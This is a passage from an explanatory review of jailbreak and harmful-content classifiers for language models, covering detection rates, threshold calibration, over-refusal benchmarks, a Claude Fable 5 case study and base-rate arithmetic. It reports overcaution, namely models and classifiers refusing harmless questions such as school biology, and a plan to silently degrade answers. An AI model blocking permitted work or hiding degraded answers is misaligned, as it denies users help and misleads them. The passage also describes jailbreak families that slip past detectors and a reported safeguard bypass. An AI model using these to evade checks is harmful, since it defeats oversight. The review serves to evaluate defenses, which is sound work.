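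Two of the studies tested detectors on AutoDAN prompts. The detector that Piet and colleagues retrained every week caught 9% of them. In the study by Xin and colleagues, Llama Guard caught 61% to 76%, even before the model answered. AutoDAN's text looked different from the human-written jailbreaks that the retrained detector had learned from. Llama Guard looks for harmful content, and AutoDAN leaves the request in plain words. When CodeChameleon encrypted the request, Llama Guard flagged only 35% to 56% of the prompts.

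Checking answers as well as prompts also improves the results. Llama Guard flagged 39% of the CodeChameleon prompts and 85% of GPT-4o's answers to them, and only 13% of the attempts passed both checks. A disguised prompt can hide the request from the filter, but the answer usually has to be readable to be useful. Fomin, Young, and Wang and colleagues tested detection from prompts alone, so their results may understate how much a service would catch if it also screened its model's answers.

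The studies seem to conflict most directly over Llama Guard, which caught 96% of plain harmful prompts in one study but about 22% of the public harmful prompts in Young's. Young's public set consisted mostly of jailbreaks shared online, and its largest source appears to be the same collection that Piet and colleagues had cleaned for their dataset. Of the 2,674 prompts they examined from that collection, 866 were jailbreaks with no harmful request and only 72 were general-purpose jailbreaks with one. The rest were mostly role-play and other material. If Young's sample was similar, many of the prompts Llama Guard missed contained nothing harmful except the jailbreak itself. An operator who wants to block jailbreak attempts would count these as errors, but one who wants to block only harmful requests might not.

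The type of classifier matters as well. Fomin trained simple probes on a few datasets, as did Wang and colleagues, while developers of guard models can use much larger and more varied collections. The near-total failures in *False Sense of Security* may therefore not be typical of commercial filters. Young's results suggest that guard models can still have a milder form of the problem, since the best of them lost more than half of their detection rate on his new prompts.

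The findings fit Sommer and Paxson's argument, though the evidence that classifiers catch variations of known attacks is stronger than the evidence that they miss new kinds. To measure how often they miss new kinds, researchers would need harmful requests written after the guard models were trained, labels that do not depend on one author's view of harm, and a similar number of new harmless requests in the same styles. Young's new set contained only ten harmless prompts, so a guard model that flagged everything would have been 93% accurate on it, far more accurate than any model he tested.

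## Harmless inputs of kinds the test left out

A classifier's false-positive rate depends on which harmless inputs it receives. An operator who picks a threshold using a set of harmless examples assumes that harmless live traffic will resemble them. If the traffic is messier, the operator gets more false alarms than planned. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the classifier then catches fewer attacks.

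### Setting a threshold on harmless examples

Operators often start from a false-positive budget, the largest share of harmless inputs they are willing to flag. They score a set of harmless examples, called a calibration set, and choose the threshold that only the budgeted share exceeds. For a budget α and a calibration set C, the threshold is a quantile of the scores:

t = the (1 − α) quantile of s(x) for all x in C

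With 200 examples and a budget of 5%, ten examples score above t. The calculation uses no harmful examples, so the detection rate is whatever share of harmful inputs scores above t.

The threshold depends on the highest-scoring harmless examples, which a tidy dataset tends to lack. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, and 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated set score above it. In live traffic, 80% of harmless prompts are similar to these and 20% are messier, such as pasted code, swearing and role-play, and 45% of the messier ones score above 0.6. The false-positive rate in use is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 45% = 13%. To get back to 5%, the operator has to raise the threshold, and the classifier will then miss every attack that scores between the old value and the new one.

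The same confidence from a guard model can mean different things on different inputs. This is a problem for an operator who skips the calibration set and flags anything the model scores as, say, at least 90% likely to be harmful. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. They grouped each model's predictions by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct predictions, and averaged the gaps. For WildGuard, the average gap on prompts ranged from 4.4 percentage points on one dataset to 33.8 on another. On the dataset where they plotted the distribution, most of its predictions, both correct and incorrect, had a confidence above 90%. These gaps combine misses with false alarms, so they don't show how far a false-positive rate would move, but they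 are a good reason not to trust a fixed cut-off.

### A 5% budget on real prompts

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how well thresholds carry over from curated prompts to real ones. They tested five detectors with four chat models: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Four of the detectors look for jailbreaks in the chat model's internal computation:

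- MTK compares a prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful, at successive layers of the model.
- GradSafe calculates how training on the prompt would change the model's parameters, and compares this with the changes for known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's activations.
- A linear probe learns to separate the harmful from the harmless prompts in MTK's reference set.

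The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, reads only the text and gives a high score to passages that a language model considers improbable.

The researchers set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then ran the detectors on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users. The table shows the share of the ToxicChat prompts that each detector flagged.

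| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

The researchers calculated that with a sample of only 200 prompts, chance alone could raise a 5% rate to about 9%, but most of the results are above that. MTK flagged fewer real prompts when the researchers set its threshold on an equally small sample from ToxicChat, so sample size doesn't explain the gap. On WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model also exceeded the 5% budget.

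The choice of Dolly probably made the problem worse for MTK and the linear probe. Their reference prompts include 300 from Dolly, so other Dolly prompts resembled them and got low scores, which lowered the threshold. GradSafe and windowed perplexity have no such connection to Dolly, but they still went over budget on all four models.

Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts carried over better to the other, though not perfectly. The detectors also caught fewer attacks at these thresholds. With the Dolly threshold, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of jailbreaks on Llama-2 but flagged 23.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. With a threshold set on ToxicChat, it caught 57.0% of the jailbreaks and flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts. A developer who tested only on Dolly could report a detection rate of 96.5% at a false-positive rate of about 5%, which MTK would not achieve in a real chatbot.

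### How a detector can rank attacks well and still miss them

The 57.0% is an average over twelve families of jailbreaks. They include translation into Zulu, requests split into innocent-looking parts, prompts that another language model rewrites until they work, and several methods that add an odd-looking suffix to the request. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA, one of the suffix methods, but caught only 11.4% of the SAA prompts at the 5% threshold.

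The two figures are compatible because AUROC is the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, and an operator who allows at most 5% false positives uses only the first twentieth of that range. An AUROC of 0.942 means that, on average, 5.8% of harmless prompts score higher than an SAA prompt. If every SAA prompt had the same score, a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts would catch no SAA prompts, while one that flagged 6% would catch them all.

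The real scores were almost that concentrated. MTK caught 11.4% of the SAA prompts when it flagged 5.4% of the harmless ones, and all of the SAA prompts when it flagged 7.6% of the harmless ones. In a test with 500 harmless prompts, that is a difference of 11 false alarms. If the harmless and SAA scores had followed two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.942, MTK would have caught about 73% of the SAA prompts when it flagged 5.4% of the harmless ones.

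Tehabsim and colleagues consider the Llama-2 result fragile because a slightly different sample of harmless prompts could have moved the threshold below the SAA scores. The failure on Llama-3 was more stable. The AUROC there was 0.918, and MTK caught 0.2% of the SAA prompts.

The original SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request, so the researchers built 850 more, each with a different request. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the suffixes, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%, so the suffixes had moved most of the requests below the threshold.

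Families other than SAA also had this problem. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and chat model, 11 had at least one family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%. With SAA excluded, nine still did, usually because of the Zulu prompts.

#### The 1% budget

An operator may need a stricter budget than 5%, especially where harmful requests are rare and most alarms would be false. Tehabsim and colleagues also set thresholds for 1%. The table shows the range across the four chat models. Each figure is an average over the twelve families, and both thresholds were set on real prompts.

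| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate, 5% budget | Detection rate, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.91–0.96 | 55–74% | 13–37% |
| Linear probe | 0.88–0.95 | 40–71% | 19–42% |
| GradSafe | 0.79–0.95 | 35–70% | 18–22% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.59–0.93 | 9–53% | 1–27% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.52–0.60 | 12–25% | 9–17% |

At a 1% false-positive budget, the highest detection rate for an internal detector was 41.6%, from the linear probe on Llama-3. MTK had the highest AUROC on that model, 0.962, but the stricter threshold cut its detection rate from 74.2% to 17.4%, while the share of harmless test prompts it flagged fell only from 3.2% to 0.6%. More than half of the attacks therefore scored between the two thresholds, along with less than 3% of the harmless prompts. This overlap has little effect on AUROC but determines the detection rate at a 1% budget.

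Some of the shortfall could come from wrong labels. The researchers used about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts for calibration, so only about ten score above a 1% threshold. Ten harmful prompts mislabeled as harmless could therefore be enough to determine that threshold. This is plausible because *CourtGuard*'s audit found many such errors in ToxicChat. The 5% threshold depends on about 50 prompts, so a few wrong labels would affect it less.

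The 41.6% ceiling also applies only to these four detectors, on small and fairly old chat models. In some cases the researchers had to adapt a detector to a model it was not built for. A large guard model may not do as badly at 1%, but a high AUROC would not be evidence that it does better.

Windowed perplexity was the worst detector overall, yet even with a 1% false-positive budget it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, because the suffixes are such improbable text. An operator could run it alongside MTK, and each would catch some of the attacks the other misses. But their false alarms can add up, so two detectors with a 1% budget each could together flag up to 2% of harmless prompts.

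### Adding examples of the missed attack

An operator who discovers that a detector misses SAA might add examples of SAA to its reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this with MTK, which depends on its reference prompts in a way that is easy to follow. At each layer of the chat model, MTK sorts the reference prompts by how close they are to the new prompt. It then takes the k nearest harmless ones and computes their average position in the full list:

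r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + … + m_k)/k

Here m_j is the number of harmful reference prompts that are closer than the j-th nearest harmless one. If k is 3 and no harmful prompts are closer, the harmless prompts are in positions 1, 2 and 3, and r is 2. If they are in positions 2, 4 and 6, r is 4. Finally, MTK checks whether the sequence of r values across the layers is unusual for a harmless prompt.

The researchers replaced 200 of the 800 harmful reference prompts with SAA-style prompts. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They reset the 5% threshold each time and averaged the results over three versions of the reference set. Each cell gives the detection rate for SAA, followed by the average for the other eleven families.

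| Reference set | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% / 61% | 0.2% / 79% | 44% / 47% | 1% / 56% |
| Ordinary replacements | 0% / 56% | 0.2% / 79% | 36% / 42% | 1% / 56% |
| SAA-style replacements | 71% / 56% | 100% / 73% | 32% / 10% | 100% / 49% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, MTK went from missing nearly all SAA prompts to catching every one, but its detection of the other families fell by six or seven points. On Llama-2, detection of SAA also improved, with no loss on the other families compared with the control. On Mistral, the change slightly reduced detection of SAA and lowered average detection of the other families to 10%.

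Changing the reference set alters the scores of harmless prompts as well as attacks. The operator then needs a new threshold, which changes detection for every attack family. A developer who added examples of one attack and tested only on that attack would have missed the damage on Mistral.

Even random choices of reference prompts made a large difference. When the researchers changed only the reference set, the share of SAA prompts that MTK caught on Mistral ranged from none to all. MTK's developers released one configuration for each chat model. Out of 50 random configurations, theirs had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers chose the released configurations, but a buyer should expect a typical configuration to do somewhat worse than the released one.

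### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Researchers also write harmless prompts that a classifier is likely to get wrong. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses 250 safe questions, 25 in each of ten types, to test whether chat models refuse too much. The types include words with an innocent second meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), violent words with a safe target ("kill weeds in my garden"), and questions about crimes in video games. Another 200 prompts change the safe ones as little as possible to make them unsafe, for example by replacing "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". These catch models that answer everything, which would get a perfect score on the safe prompts alone.

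With Meta's original instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context, such as a game or a film. Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to oversensitivity to certain words. Ordinary harmless prompts would rarely have revealed the problem, because few contain words like "kill". The matched pairs also help show whether a model responds to the meaning of a request or only to its vocabulary.

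A model's total score on XSTest is a poor forecast of how often it will refuse safe questions in use, because the test gives its ten types of safe question equal weight by design. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions overall, but 52% of those about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. It refused none in seven of the ten types. Its refusal rate in use would depend mostly on how often people ask about fictional characters' private details.

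OR-Bench is another source of difficult harmless prompts, which Tehabsim and colleagues used as a control. MTK's reference set already contains 200 OR-Bench prompts, so a good result on the rest is weaker evidence about unfamiliar prompts, as with any test from a source used in training.

#### Trigger words for prompt injection

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a similar test for guards against prompt injection. They ranked words by frequency in a set of attacks and in a set of harmless prompts, and picked those that ranked much higher among the attacks, such as "ignore". A language model and three human evaluators removed unsuitable words, leaving 113. GPT-4o mini then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words. The resulting test, NotInject, has 339 prompts, 113 for each number of words.

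All four open guards that Li and Liu tested on NotInject flagged more than 40% of its sentences, all of which are harmless. Li and Liu report this as accuracy below 60% and compare it with the 50% expected from random guessing. The comparison isn't very helpful, because a guard that flagged nothing would be 100% accurate.

Li and Liu also built their own guard, InjecGuard. They trained a first version and, to find its trigger words, fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens and added them to the training data. They did not train on NotInject, but they produced the new sentences with the same language model and much the same method as they had used for NotInject. InjecGuard's good result on NotInject is therefore only moderate evidence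 that it has stopped relying on trigger words in text that people write.

By 2026, several guard models had almost no false positives on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that its own LLaDA-Guard and Google's ShieldGemma flagged none of the 339 prompts. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the prompts with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three, while Granite flagged 1.8% and 10.6%. These guards look for harmful content in general, so sentences containing "ignore" are an easier test for them than for a guard trained to find injections. A guard with no false positives can also miss a lot of harm, as ShieldGemma did in the 14-model comparison.

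These tests are useful for finding particular faults, and a developer can rerun them after every update. But they cover only confusions that their designers thought of or found in existing attack data. XSTest consists of single-sentence English questions and has no long documents, conversations or work files. Later tools often reuse its prompts unchanged. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing language models, uses the same 450 prompts, as did Artificial Analysis in its comparison of guard models.

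### Claude Fable 5

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic deliberately blocked many harmless requests. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older model answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and at launch the fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8.

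Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". Most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back for now. The company expected this to annoy some users but wanted to release the model quickly. It said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

An average of that kind can hide a complete failure for one group. If 3% of sessions involved biology and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, the overall rate could still be below 5%, even though a biology teacher could hardly use the model.

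#### Complaints from users

In *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Claburn (2026) collected users' reports of refusals on the day after the launch. According to *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and was moved to the weaker model, although the same question soon worked normally. Silicon Canals reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

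One user measured the problem. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a test with 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, using the first 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all of them. Fable 5's classifiers blocked the following numbers:

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
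| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes. The overall rate of 36% isn't an estimate for ordinary use, since half of the subjects were in or near biology and chemistry. The test also doesn't prove that the classifiers were more likely to block school biology than virology, because a difference of four questions out of 15 could be chance. But it leaves little doubt that they were blocking basic coursework. The test ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where each block appeared as an error instead of an answer from the older model. Such an error can stop a longer automated task.

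The false positives also affected people evaluating the model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test. Its ranking in such tests depended on whether testers counted a refusal as a failure or accepted the older model's answer.

The most heated dispute was about requests for help developing advanced language models. Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5's answers to these requests worse without telling users, so people whose requests were wrongly flagged would have had no way to notice or report it. After an outcry, the company switched to visible fallbacks. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

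#### The safety margin

On June 12, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a band of probably harmless ones that the company calls a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. One reason is that a wide margin makes a classifier less likely to miss harmful requests. Another is that many jailbreaks move a request only slightly past the classifier's boundary, and with a wide margin the attacker still gets nothing dangerous. Anthropic put the Amazon technique among these jailbreaks because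 every older model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit in the report.

The reasoning fits a simple calculation of expected cost. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is cheaper on average when

pH > (1 − p)B, or p > B/(B + H)

If H, the harm from answering a harmful request, is 10,000 times B, the harm from blocking a harmless one, the operator should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Nearly all the blocked requests near that threshold will be harmless. Giving the user an answer from an older model instead lowers B and justifies a wider margin, while an error that halts hours of work raises B. Anthropic has not described its decision in these terms, and the hard part in practice would be estimating H and p, the probability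 that a request is harmful.

Anthropic responded to the Amazon report with a retrained classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company said the new classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The MTK experiment showed a similar trade-off, but there better coverage of one attack reduced detection of other attacks rather than increasing false positives. Anthropic did not say how much false positives would increase, so outsiders can't judge whether the trade-off was reasonable.

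#### The August update

In August, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had intentionally launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked". It believed that Fable 5 could seriously help someone developing a biological weapon, and that such a person could disguise the work as ordinary research. Developing a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the germ it protects against. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

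To build the new classifier, Anthropic rewrote the rules for allowed and blocked content, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses. It asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. People could now get help with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for much of their work.

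The 85% is the fall in the number of flags, not in the false-positive rate. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful. The new one would flag 150, which could include all 50 harmful requests or very few. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use content, but gives no detection rate. Even so, most of the requests that were no longer flagged were probably harmless, because the old classifier had blocked almost everything about biology.

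Raising the old classifier's threshold would have let through more dangerous questions along with more harmless ones. Retraining a classifier on examples of harmless biology questions can lower their scores without changing the scores of dangerous requests, if the classifier learns the distinction well. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling the two apart, which would mean that some of the false positives in June came from a lack of suitable harmless examples and not only from caution.

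The safeguards on the newer Fable 5.2 are still broad. Anthropic's help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, tells users to expect frequent fallbacks in cybersecurity work. By September 2026, biology, the source of most of the early complaints, had one of the lowest false-positive rates of any category. The page also says that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A harmless question can therefore trigger a fallback because of text the user never typed.

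## Rare harms and false alarms at scale

A classifier that flags only 1% of harmless inputs can still be wrong about nearly everything it flags, if harm is rare enough. In many benchmarks about half of the examples are harmful, but harm is usually far rarer in live traffic, so precision is lower there. Lower precision means that a larger share of the people a classifier blocks or reports have done nothing wrong.

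### Bayes' theorem applied to alarms

Let p be the prevalence, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Of N inputs, pN are harmful, and the classifier flags dpN of those. The other (1 − p)N are harmless, and it flags f(1 − p)N of them. Precision is the share of all these flags that are right:

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

This is Bayes' theorem, which here converts the probability of a flag given harm into the probability of harm given a flag. The table applies it to a classifier with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

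| Harmful share of inputs | Correct flags per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

When harm is rare, reducing false positives improves precision much more than catching the last few harmful inputs. A flag multiplies the odds that an input is harmful by d/f, which is 95 here. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, a flag raises those odds from 1:999 to 95:999. Perfect detection would increase the multiplier only to 100, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would increase it to 950.

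### Axelsson's calculation

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this formula to network intrusion detectors. Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who also had other duties. The site's computers wrote 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day, and there were two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Prevalence was therefore 20 in 1,000,000, or one in 50,000.

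With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, about 66% of alarms would be real. If the detector caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rose to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson treated every ten records as one event, so the higher rate would produce about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. The officer might have time to check them all, but Axelsson expected that nobody would still care about the alarms.

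His evidence on this point came from studies of power stations, paper mills and similar workplaces, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm when half of its warnings are false. He found no such experiments in computer security. He also acknowledged that he had assumed the prevalence of intrusions, because figures on real ones were hard to get.

Axelsson then compared his target of one false alarm per 100,000 events with published test results. Several detectors had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher, though a few came close to the target. In one large test, run for the US defense research agency DARPA, detection rates fell sharply on new attacks but false alarms did not increase. Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had changed the attacks but kept the same sort of background traffic. If so, the test, like many guard-model benchmarks, had too little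 variety among its harmless examples to show how many false alarms a detector would raise in use.

### How rare harm is

Companies have since published some measurements of prevalence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of conversation that call for special care:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
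|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users is based on explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such estimates a lot. If 0.01% of messages actually show signs of psychosis or mania and a detector finds all of them, a false-positive rate of 0.01% would double the count. The company compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

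Social media platforms report low prevalence too. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook was 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. The prevalence of violent and graphic content was 0.20% to 0.21% on Facebook and 0.14% to 0.15% on Instagram.

Meta also reports that about 91% of its enforcement decisions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct. These figures show that high precision is possible when most content is harmless, but only if the false-positive rate is very low. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it removed less than 1% of content. If about 9% of removals were mistakes, wrongful removals would affect less than 0.09% of content. This is consistent with Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which gives a figure of less than 0.1% for the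 last quarter of 2025. A bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives during that quarter, so precision can change suddenly. Meta's precision figures are also averages, and precision could be much lower for a rare kind of violation.

None of these figures covers people who try to get help with weapons from an AI model. The available production figures for that harm are flag rates.

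### What a flag rate can tell an outsider

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They learn mainly from examples that a language model writes from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports a test of a chemical weapons version on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. It increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. An earlier prototype, designed to be as hard to get past as possible, refused about 44% of traffic.

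Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a flag rate of 0.05% for a newer system. They measured it during December 2025 in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers score live traffic without acting on it. Their comparison of four designs gives these results:

| Design | Flag rate on live traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 0.073% | 100% |
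| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 28% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier (final system) | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the new design's improvement, since the later version of the older design already flagged only 0.073%. Two of the alternatives flagged less than the final system, but they cost more to run and did worse in red-teaming.

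A flag rate counts correct flags and false alarms together, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It does limit how high precision can be. The bottom of the fraction in Bayes' formula, pd + (1 − p)f, is the share of all inputs that the classifier flags. The formula therefore becomes:

precision = prevalence × detection rate / flag rate

A classifier can't detect more than 100% of harmful exchanges, so its precision can't exceed prevalence divided by flag rate. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a flag rate of 0.05% caps precision at 2%. In a million exchanges, the classifier would flag 500, of which at most ten would be harmful. For half of the flags to be correct at the same flag rate, at least one exchange in 4,000 would have to be harmful. The prevalence of one in 100,000 is only an illustration, and an outsider who doesn't know the real prevalence can't work out the real precision.

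The same flag rate means that at most about one harmless exchange in 2,000 triggers a false alarm. Most users would rarely notice a problem, even if 98% of flags were wrong. However, a low flag rate is not evidence that a classifier detects harmful content well.

#### A small group of unfamiliar inputs

At flag rates this low, one kind of harmless input that the developer left out of testing can produce most of the false alarms. Suppose toxicology students' questions make up 0.1% of traffic and the classifier flags half of them. These questions add 0.05 percentage points to the false-positive rate, as much as the entire flag rate of Anthropic's final system. If a developer had measured a flag rate of 0.05% on traffic without these students, the rate in use would be about 0.1%, and the cap on precision in the previous example would fall from 2% to 1%.

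Sharma and colleagues found that false positives increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than in general traffic. An average over all users hides this, as it did with Fable 5's biology classifiers.

The flag rate can also fall when a classifier moves from a test to live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two designs so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but both flagged less than that on Anthropic's own traffic. Their thresholds were stricter than a 0.1% budget required, unlike those set for the jailbreak detectors using the curated Dolly prompts.

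### A representative day on Twitter

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested publicly available hate-speech detectors on tweets in their natural proportions. Its sample came from all tweets posted in the 24 hours beginning on September 21, 2022, with 20,000 drawn at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries where most tweets are in English, or 240,000 in total. Three people labeled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided. The share labeled hateful averaged 0.7% and ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

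The researchers measured performance by average precision, which averages a detector's precision as lowering the threshold lets it catch more of the hate. The mean across all models, languages and countries was 9.4% on the random tweets, compared with 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of test cases based on known difficulties.

Part of this gap comes from prevalence, the share of examples that are hateful, because a detector that assigns scores at random has an average precision roughly equal to it. In this case 0.7% of the tweets are hateful, so the 9.4% is about 13 times what random scores would achieve. On a test where half the examples were hateful, even a perfect detector would have only twice the average precision of random scores. Average precision is therefore a poor measure of how much worse a detector became when the inputs changed.

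The detectors' mistakes are better evidence that the inputs were also a problem. On average, 32% of the 50 tweets that the best detector scored as most hateful were merely offensive, such as insults that did not target a protected group. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, so there were many that could cause false alarms. The detectors also tended to miss hate about politics and gender. Political hate was much more common on Twitter than in academic datasets for two thirds of the languages and countries.

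Detectors did better where the targets of hate in academic datasets resembled those on Twitter, with a correlation of 0.76. The amount of labeled data had no significant correlation with performance. These results cover only 12 languages and countries, so they are suggestive, not conclusive, but they support collecting examples of the missing kinds of hate before more examples of the kinds already covered.

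Tonneau and colleagues then considered having people review the tweets that a detector flags. To catch more than 80% of the hate, people would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English alone. At a prevalence of 0.7%, the flag-rate formula implies that only about 6% of the reviewed tweets would be hateful. Reviewing 1% of tweets would catch just 20% to 40% of the hate in most languages and countries, but 14% to 28% of the reviewed tweets would be hateful.

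These figures are uncertain because the samples contained few hateful tweets, from 31 for Kenya to 430 for India. The researchers also used public detectors from 2024 and two 8-billion-parameter language models. Newer models and platforms' private systems may do better, especially if they can see the conversation around a tweet.

### Finding child abusers from account data

When messages are encrypted, a platform can't scan them for images of child abuse. Some people have suggested using machine learning to find offenders from account data instead, such as whom they contact and how often. Levy and Robinson (2022), both technical directors in British intelligence, argued in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* that this would not work well, using a published Facebook system as their example.

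The Facebook system can find half of the spammers, scammers, fake accounts and compromised accounts it looks for, with a precision of 95%. About 5% of accounts were abusive, so its false-positive rate must have been about 0.14%. Levy and Robinson expect the accounts of child sex offenders to be rarer by orders of magnitude, and they doubt that the system would detect those accounts as well as it detects spammers.

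Suppose it did, and one account in 20,000 belonged to an offender. With the same detection and false-positive rates, precision would fall from 95% to 1.8%. The system would flag about 55 innocent people for every offender it found. The prevalence is invented, but even if offenders were ten times as common, 85% of the flagged accounts would still belong to innocent people.

Levy and Robinson contrast this with PhotoDNA, which compares images with a database of known child abuse images. They report that private tests found a false-positive rate of about one in 50 billion and a detection rate above 99%, as long as nobody was trying to fool it. At those rates, precision would be about 98% even if only one image in a billion were a known abuse image. PhotoDNA achieves this by looking for copies of known images, so it can't recognize new abuse images or detect an adult who is grooming a child.

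A false alarm also has different consequences. Facebook can suspend a suspected spammer under its own rules, but police who receive a tip about child abuse may need a warrant or may visit someone's home, and a score from account data gives them no evidence to justify either step. Human review wouldn't solve this, because reviewers who can't see the messages usually can't tell whether the suspicion is correct.

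### Benchmarks that state a prevalence

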